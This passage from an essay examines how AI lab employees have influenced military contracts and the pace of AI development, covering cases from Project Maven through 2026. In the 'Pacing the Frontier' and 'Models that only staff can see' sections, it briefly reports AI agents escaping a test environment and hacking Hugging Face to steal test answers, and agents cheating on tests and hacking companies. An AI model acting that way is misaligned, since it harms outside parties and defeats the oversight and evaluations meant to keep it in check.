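OpenAI's staff and executives wanted the same thing in November 2023. Disputes over military contracts are a harder test of employees' power, because management usually wants the business that staff ask it to refuse. Employees won such a dispute outright at Google in 2018. Since then they have seen narrower changes at Microsoft and OpenAI, where outsiders also applied a lot of pressure, and they have lost twice at Google. Most of the disputed work was probably lawful, and staff might refuse in larger numbers if their leaders asked for something plainly criminal.

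### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to find and analyse objects in drone video. In early 2018 Google employees discovered that their company was quietly working on it. About 4,000 of them signed a petition asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war, and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The signatories made up about 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 staff at Google's parent company. Management defended the contract at first, but announced in June that Google would not renew it. Google also published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms.

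Google could easily have done the work without the 12 people who left. The protest succeeded because it made a small contract expensive to keep. Maven brought in a few million dollars, and replacing a dozen AI engineers at, say, $500,000 each would have cost $6 million, not counting any damage to recruitment. Google did give up the chance of much more revenue, as leaked emails showed that its sales staff expected up to $250 million a year eventually.

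Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine Google engineers had refused to build an air gap, which isolates computers from outside networks. Google needed the feature to compete for secret military work, but postponed it after they refused. The nine were a tiny share of Google's 85,000 employees, but they had some leverage because the company needed their work.

The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the programme continued. The Next Web names Palantir as Google's successor, while *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) names Amazon and Microsoft. Google's departure set back the Pentagon's plans for military AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), and senior defence officials criticised the company for leaving while it continued to work in China.

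The new principles had some effect for a while. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion military cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit them. But in December 2022 it won a share of the $9 billion contract that followed. Management could also withdraw the policy staff had won once it no longer feared their reaction. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that cited global competition for AI leadership.

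### Google and Microsoft in Israel

Google kept its Project Nimbus contract despite employee protests in April 2024. Under the $1.2 billion contract, signed in 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to Israel's government, including its military. Employees who wanted Google to drop the contract occupied offices in New York and California, including that of the head of Google's cloud business, and police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all, some of whom said they had not taken part. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that Google was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

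The company dismissed only fifty of its roughly 180,000 employees, but their dismissal was a warning to the rest. In Granovetter's terms, it raised the thresholds of colleagues who might have joined a later protest, especially if some of those dismissed had only watched.

By August 2025, Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's Israeli military contracts for more than a year. That month, an investigation by the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September, Microsoft said its own review had found evidence for parts of the story, and it cut the unit off from some cloud storage and AI services. The protesters wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, but the company kept the rest. It also dismissed several protesters,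 including people who had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith.

Smith credited the Guardian's reporting for the review. The reporters had relied on leaked company documents and on sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, so employees helped bring about the change, but mainly by disclosing information. The protesters had objected to the whole relationship, which management could defend as ordinary business, while the leak exposed a specific use that broke Microsoft's published terms against mass surveillance of civilians. The unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon.

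### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

In 2026 Anthropic's leaders refused to allow some military uses of their AI, as Google's protesters had wanted Google's leaders to do. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

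According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. The Act could have bound the company, but its engineers would still have been free to resign.

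Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he "cannot in good conscience accede", and the company complained that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on its two concerns, Fortune (2026) reported. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Congress had defined this as the risk that an adversary would sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the government had previously applied the label only to foreign companies.

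Anthropic estimated that it could lose "multiple billions" of dollars of its 2026 revenue if these measures stayed in force. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. It also gained some customers who switched to Claude because they disliked OpenAI's conduct, as described below.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence included an email in which the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei "I think we are very close here" the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk.

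In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to see a risk in a supplier that refused these uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

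Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

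The Pentagon began replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. By September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models, with October as the target, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon therefore spent about seven months switching because one of its most capable suppliers had refused, though it could still use Claude during that time.

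None of this shows what Anthropic's staff could have done on their own. They did not have to oppose their management, and nobody knows how many would have left if Amodei had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees at other labs saw that the Pentagon could pit the companies against each other. In the week of Hegseth's deadline, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies' leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the two uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported more than 450. The letter eventually had about 800 signatures from Google and 100 from OpenAI.

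The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. They added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Kuran's point about hidden preferences applies here to companies as well as individuals. If Google's and OpenAI's leaders would each refuse only if the other did, both may give in even though both would rather refuse.

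But the signatories could reveal only their own views, and the decision was up to their chief executives. The signatories made a request without threatening to quit. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting.

More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits, The Decoder reported. A coalition of worker groups at Google, Amazon and Microsoft also urged their companies to refuse and asked them to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies.

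In March, 38 employees of AI companies, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They argued that punishing the company would discourage open debate among the people who best understand AI's catastrophic risks. Lin cited the brief when she found that the government's measures would deter others from speaking, although the government had not contested that point. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the Washington case, which the Pentagon won. OpenAI had told the government that it opposed the designation, which reduced the risk its employees took by signing.

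### OpenAI revises its contract

OpenAI had said its Pentagon deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Critics quickly found gaps in the wording on surveillance. Employees questioned the deal in public, and some customers cancelled ChatGPT and moved to Claude, which reached first place in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Altman later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic".

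Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out new terms that forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The two sides had not yet signed the new language when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on it.

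The revision addressed a real objection. TechRadar reported that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the original language had left legitimate questions unanswered about legal forms of surveillance that AI makes possible. But the word "intentional" leaves room for argument about Americans whose messages an agency collects while watching foreigners. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's shifting explanations only raised more questions about how far it would go for the government.

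OpenAI kept its military contract but changed the terms. This is the clearest success for protest in 2026, though employees can claim only part of the credit. About 100 of OpenAI's several thousand employees had signed the joint letter, and the loss of customers hurt the company more immediately. At least one senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

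### Google signs anyway

In April 2026 Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not see what the military did with its models on those networks, so refusing was the only way to be sure the company had no part in harm. A third of them withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

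Google signed within days and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Employee signatures later reached about 1,000, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). That was about 0.5 percent of a workforce that had grown to roughly 190,000, or a tenth of the share that had signed over Maven.

Google also accepted weaker limits than OpenAI. Under its contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google must remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful government use. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly called it "shameful".

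The day after Google announced the contract, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, stopped working. She took sick leave and holiday, then resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she also objected to Nimbus. The other researchers who quit AI labs in protest that autumn mostly feared that AI would turn against humanity. Liguori had joined DeepMind to work on routing power through electrical grids, so her exit did little to slow the military work, though her farewell letter may have influenced colleagues.

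Some of Liguori's London colleagues had looked for a more lasting way to organise. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 DeepMind staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, after Google dropped its weapons pledge. A union could give employees a way to coordinate outside the company's channels, and perhaps legal cover for a strike. When Liguori left, she still discussed unionisation as a means of dissent, but the drive had not ended either contract.

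### Why did Maven succeed where later protests failed?

The table compares the five protests. Anthropic's case is missing because its management did the refusing.

| Protest | Staff openly involved | Departures | Contract | Rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 (5%) | At least 12 resigned | A few million dollars, with hopes of more | Took over the work | Google left |
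| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | Dozens at sit-ins | About 50 dismissed | $1.2 billion, shared | Amazon held the other part | No change |
| Microsoft, Israel, 2025 | Small groups, over many months | Several dismissed | Some services to one unit | Amazon a likely replacement | Services withdrawn |
| OpenAI, Pentagon, 2026 | About 100 on the joint letter | At least 1 resigned | Access to classified networks | Anthropic had refused | Terms tightened |
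| Google, Pentagon, 2026 | About 1,000 (0.5%) | At least 1 resigned | Part of a market worth tens of billions | OpenAI and xAI had signed | No change |

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, partly blames layoffs for the change. People who fear for their jobs have more to lose by protesting, and a third of Google's signatories signed anonymously, which suggests that this fear is real. But layoffs cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's staff worked in the same industry that spring and their company made some concessions. Leading AI researchers also had plenty of other job offers.

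Laura Nolan also said that Google learned from Maven to restrict internal communication. It shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal, or even the letter against it, because management had never clearly announced the negotiations or the contract. At OpenAI, by contrast, Altman announced the deal himself and the press covered every revision, so staff could easily find out what there was to object to.

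Other companies were also ready to take over Maven in 2018, so rivals' willingness to sign does not by itself explain what has changed since. Refusing also costs more now, because Google gave up only a few million dollars then but would now be leaving a market worth tens of billions to its main competitors. Rivals also affect what protesters can achieve. An employee who only wants her own company to stay out can succeed even if a competitor takes the contract, but one who wants to prevent the military use itself needs all the capable suppliers to refuse.

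Retaliation by the state is new. Officials harshly criticized Google in 2018, but Anthropic faced exclusion from military contracts and the possible loss of billions. Any Google employee who asked Pichai to follow Amodei was asking him to risk the same treatment. However, Google had returned to military cloud work in 2022 and dropped its pledge a year before anyone threatened Anthropic, so the retaliation reinforced a decision that management had largely made already.

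The product has also changed since Maven, which was a separate project with its own engineers, so people could decline to work on it. Gemini is a general-purpose model that thousands of people improve for ordinary customers, and the Pentagon benefits from all their work. Only a few tasks, such as installing the model on a classified network or adjusting its filters, are specifically military, so staff cannot easily withdraw their labour from the military use alone. The people who do those tasks may have as much leverage as the nine engineers had in 2018, but a thousand of their colleagues do not exercise that leverage by signing a petition.

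The size of the market and management's wish to enter it probably explain more than any loss of employee leverage. Staff never withheld enough work to stop a project in any of these disputes, so they have not tested how much leverage they have.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said the president and the American people should decide such things, "not unelected tech executives". The argument applies at least as strongly to engineers, who are also unelected. If a few hundred of them could stop a lawful defence programme, they would hold public power without being accountable to the public.

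The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it cannot expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court's majority shared the practical worry behind this argument, writing that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in a meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception.

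Amodei wrote in reply that he agreed the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Thayer grants that companies are free to decline business, and a company that states its limits in advance and leaves if the customer dislikes them is using that freedom.

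The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The two restrictions were promises in a contract. The government still feared that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgements into a model before delivery. Judge Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it. The appeals court majority gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement of the risk.

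Critics also question how much protection the word "lawful" gives. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies may buy Americans' personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Congress passed the main surveillance laws before AI made this easy, and has not voted to allow it. A contract for all lawful uses therefore lets the executive set the limits by interpreting old statutes, even though the legislature is also part of elected government. The obvious remedy is a new law. TechRadar reported that Brown, who welcomed OpenAI's revised terms, also argued that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

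Some objections concern whether a model can do the job more than who has the authority to decide its use. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, wrote that no current language model belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Engineers who know how a model fails can say so without claiming a right to command, and a commander would want that information.

Hegseth's argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve each operation during a war. It is much weaker against a company or an engineer who declines the work beforehand, since the Pentagon can go elsewhere, as it did. The argument covers only lawful uses, but an official who intends to misuse a model will call the use lawful, and employees who see only the contract will have trouble proving otherwise.

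## Can staff slow or redirect AI development itself?

Employees who object to a military contract want their company to turn away a customer, while those who think AI is advancing too fast object to the company's main business. Many in the second group do that work themselves, which should give them more leverage because a lab cannot yet train a new model without its researchers. But they are also asking the company to give up far more.

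### Pacing the Frontier

In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to steal the answers to their test.

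The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

At launch, 1,134 people had signed. GitHub user akrolsmir copied the public list that day and counted 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, a smaller lab. The total had passed 1,300 by 4 August, according to Gottheimer, a congressman who endorsed the request (*STATEMENT*, 2026). The 191 Google signatories were about 0.1 percent of the company's workforce. Roughly five times as many Google employees had signed the April letter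 against classified military work.

The list also included many of the signatories' bosses. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

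### Can a letter restrain managers who endorse it?

A petition puts pressure on managers if it asks for something they would rather not do and if refusing would harm them. This one met neither condition at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the petition. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's endorsement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", according to the text reprinted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. A month after the petition, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than its best released one.

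Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The labs would answer that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a lab that slows alone loses ground to its rivals. If that is right, it makes sense to ask the government for help, and a chief executive who signs need not be a hypocrite. But signing is as easy for an executive who expects a binding rule never to come as for one who would slow down under it, so the signature doesn't help staff tell them apart.

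Meta is an exception. On the day its chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". The 62 Meta employees were publicly disagreeing with their chief executive, although the chief scientist's signature must have made that easier.

A letter that leaders endorse can still help staff later by showing them which colleagues share their worries and giving them a public position to hold their leaders to. Even so, 267 of the signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Their leaders' signatures evidently did not reassure them completely, though some may have worried more about strangers or future employers. Among the signatories who gave their names, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, and OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang in October.

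### The resignations

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. His complaint was milder than the reaction suggested. According to Antonin, he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Because he had given up his shares, readers had less reason to suspect him of exaggerating the company's power to promote it.

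Like Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks backed Coxon. Marks, who leads another Anthropic team that works on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Nolan reported. Neither Hubinger nor Marks resigned with Coxon. In Granovetter's terms, one person's exit had met their threshold for speaking publicly but not for leaving. Their support also made Coxon more credible to outsiders, because people who still worked at Anthropic were confirming his account of the company.

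The attention he got also depended on timing. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings had failed to spread because people were less receptive to them. By September, the Hugging Face break-in and a run of AI breakthroughs had changed that, so a fairly ordinary resignation drew wide attention. Future resignations may not come under the same conditions.

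Benton, a former colleague of Coxon's, had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and meant to explain his decision at some point, but Coxon's resignation and post prompted him to say more right away. He expected little political will to restrain AI as long as nobody outside the companies could see how advanced their newest models were.

### What can staff take credit for?

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers and other employees at OpenAI said they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

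The timing fits the employees' account, and people with no reason to flatter them offer some support for it. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. Top researchers are also very scarce, and pay packages for a few of them reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, so it would be surprising if executives ignored them.

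But OpenAI's spokesperson said that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued on 3 September by the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, cited AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked real companies. Sources close to the labs told Curi that executives had also adapted to a political backlash, and that companies which expect some regulation would rather shape it than just resist it. OpenAI might well have backed the same bills without any pressure from its staff.

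The effects of staff pressure are hard to separate from those of the incidents, which caused much of that pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training over the summer while they investigated what their models had done. Nolan attributed the pauses partly to concerns staff raised in July, but Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI's pause. The employees' claim is most plausible for Brockman's donation, because they had criticised a specific plan that he could cancel himself. It is weaker for the bills, since lawmakers, voters and OpenAI's lobbyists also influenced them.

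### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Safety researchers often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and they can't do that if a new design hides the reasoning. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

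OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not say what the violations were (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

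Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking information for a press article about a less monitorable design, and said the article had damaged their own work.

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he replied, and the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while he did it.
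- Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders, had kept his managers informed, and understood that senior people supported his work.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

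The researchers and OpenAI agree that Korbak and Balesni shared information with outsiders and that Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether the rules at the time forbade any of this and whether it justified dismissal. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing its findings, though it may have privacy or legal reasons not to. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the company enforced a reasonable rule or used the rule to remove people it found inconvenient.

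The effect on colleagues does not depend on which is true. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Employees who know exactly what the rules forbid can follow them and still object, but if they have to guess, cautious people will also avoid things the company would have allowed. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI for written rules on working with outside safety organisations.

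They also asked the company to keep its models monitorable, and to honour Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut off METR's access. That apparently did not happen, since by 19 November Mowshowitz was referring in *AI #195* (2026) to OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators". Outside evaluators could partly replace the channel the three had provided, and OpenAI cannot dismiss them in quite the same way, although it can end their access.

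### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In his appeal to lab employees, published a week after the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio invited them to join his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and Bengio wrote that LawZero lacks time and people like his readers. He has an interest in recruiting them, but the offer also means that a researcher who quits a lab does not have to give up safety research.

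In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) attacked the view, which he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), that safety-minded staff are obliged to quit. Alexander would prefer a global pause, perhaps lasting decades, but wants a fallback in case nobody can get one. In the fallback, companies that take safety seriously stay ahead of the others, then stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead to make it safe. If the lead is only six months, they will need excellent safety teams to use it well. Someone must also make sure that the companies stop, and the fallback fails if the people most likely to insist on it have already resigned.

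Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. He also thought it obvious that quitting while raising the alarm works. Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Alexander's fallback amounts in practice to the plan of people who openly want to dominate AI, since both groups think they are the good guys and should therefore get there first. His objection matters for misuse because a lead large enough to let a lab stop safely would also let it use its model against everyone else. Employees who stay for the sake of Alexander's plan therefore have to trust their leaders to be well-intentioned as well as cautious.

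Much of the disagreement is about how replaceable a researcher is and whether she has more influence inside the lab or outside it. Suppose a researcher's work brings a dangerous model forward by ten days, and a replacement would do 90 percent of it. Quitting then delays the model by one day. If she stays, she might have a 1 in 20 chance of persuading the lab to pause for 60 days, an average delay of three days. On these numbers she should stay. But if resigning publicly also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ten-year global pause, that adds 3.65 days to the average delay from quitting, so she should quit.

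Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to settle the matter. Alexander complains that people give up the fallback for "infinitesimal" improvements in the odds of a global pause, but a tiny chance of a very long pause can outweigh a fair chance of a short one. He could answer that a pause's timing matters as well as its length, because research done with the most advanced AI, just before AI becomes dangerous, may achieve more than years of earlier work.

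The case for leaving also depends on the job. Coxon's pretraining work made models more capable, so his absence slowed Anthropic a little, at least until it replaced him. A safety researcher may not speed up the dangerous model at all, and her replacement may be less careful. Bengio has to assume that her work inside does little good, or that she could do much more outside, to advise her to leave. Those who advise her to stay have to assume that leaders listen to her, and will still listen when that means losing a lead over their rivals.

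Having worried researchers on staff does not guarantee that a company will keep its safety promises. Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). It did so despite employing many of the industry's most worried researchers. However, Coxon's warning carried further because Hubinger and Marks were still at Anthropic to confirm it. If everyone who agreed with him had already left, the company could have described them all as disgruntled former employees.

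Employees can also take a middle course by asking to move off capability research. Irving (2026) described a similar step for companies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, where he argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a lab stops training more capable models, moves the affected staff to safety and product work, and resumes if no other lab follows. An employee who moves keeps her salary and can still see what the lab is doing, but managers can give her task to a colleague unless several people ask together.

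### Models that only staff can see

Labs also have models that the public never uses. Nolan reported that OpenAI said one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Afterwards the company deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

Keeping a powerful model internal protects the public from criminals who could otherwise sign up to use it, but it did not protect Hugging Face from an intrusion that OpenAI later connected to its own tests. It can also leave a lab's leaders with a far more capable system than anyone outside has, and without customers, journalists or independent researchers who might notice something wrong while using it. Staff are then almost the only people who could detect misuse, and they may be slow to do so. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion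 days before OpenAI made the connection.

Benton warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and called for stricter rules on reporting safety incidents and near misses. Such rules would also help staff, because an employee who noticed a problem could point to a duty to report it instead of relying on her managers' goodwill.

### Pledges to refuse certain uses

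Staff could also agree in advance on what they will refuse to do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes a coalition of researchers across the frontier labs who would set red lines for certain uses of AI and enforce them with boycotts. Forethought thinks that employers, and through them the government, would have to take these researchers seriously while their skills are so scarce.

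Each member would make an individual pledge, which Forethought says avoids antitrust problems. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies that agree to produce less can harm their customers. Benton wrote that labs would currently risk liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together, which is one reason they cannot easily escape their prisoner's dilemma alone. An engineer who pledges not to build a tool for tracking dissidents, however, commits only her own labour, and her employer has agreed to nothing with its rivals.

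Forethought does not develop the legal argument. A pledge is safest for each signatory if it takes effect only once, say, 200 others have made it, because nobody then has to refuse alone. That would solve Granovetter's problem of who goes first. But making each promise depend more on the others also makes it look less individual, and a court might treat the whole scheme as an agreement.

The pledges would suit specific misuses better than the general pace of development. An engineer who has pledged "I will not help remove safeguards for a secret user" can recognise that task when she is asked to do it. She would find it much harder to tell which daily tasks contribute to AI advancing too fast, since most of a lab's work does. If the pledges were public, managers could also give the task to someone who had not signed. Nearly everyone able to do the task would therefore need to sign, which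 is feasible for a small team of specialists but difficult across a company.

Forethought points to the Federation of American Scientists as a model. It was founded in 1945 by people who had worked on the atomic bomb, and they supported the McMahon Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under civilian instead of military control. This is an encouraging precedent for scientists who want to influence a law, but they backed the Act after the bomb existed, and Forethought does not suggest that they got it passed by refusing to work.

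## What does the law protect when private employees act together or speak out?

An engineer who keeps a pledge to refuse certain work may need legal protection if her employer punishes her. American law gives private employees an almost complete right to quit. Their right to protest together is narrower because it depends on whether the protest concerns their own jobs. Several legislatures have also passed or proposed whistleblower protections for AI workers, but these cover catastrophes better than misuse.

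### The freedom to quit

Most American employment is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time without giving a reason. An engineer can resign without permission, but a lab can also dismiss her for declining a task unless a specific law forbids it.

California has an exception for illegal orders. In Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield (1980), the state's supreme court let a man sue an oil company he said had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The state's labour code now forbids employers to punish anyone for refusing to take part in a violation of a statute or regulation. This protects an engineer who refuses a plainly criminal order, even if she refuses alone. But a California appeals court held in Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles (2019) that the activity must actually be illegal, so she is not protected if she honestly but mistakenly believes it is.

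California also makes it easy to move to a competitor. State law has voided most non-compete agreements since 1872, and since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states. An engineer in San Francisco can leave one lab and immediately join another, provided she takes no trade secrets. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in London had contracts that barred them from joining a rival for up to a year while receiving full pay. This paid leave reduces the income they lose by quitting, but it also makes their departure less alarming to Google.

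### Joint action over working conditions

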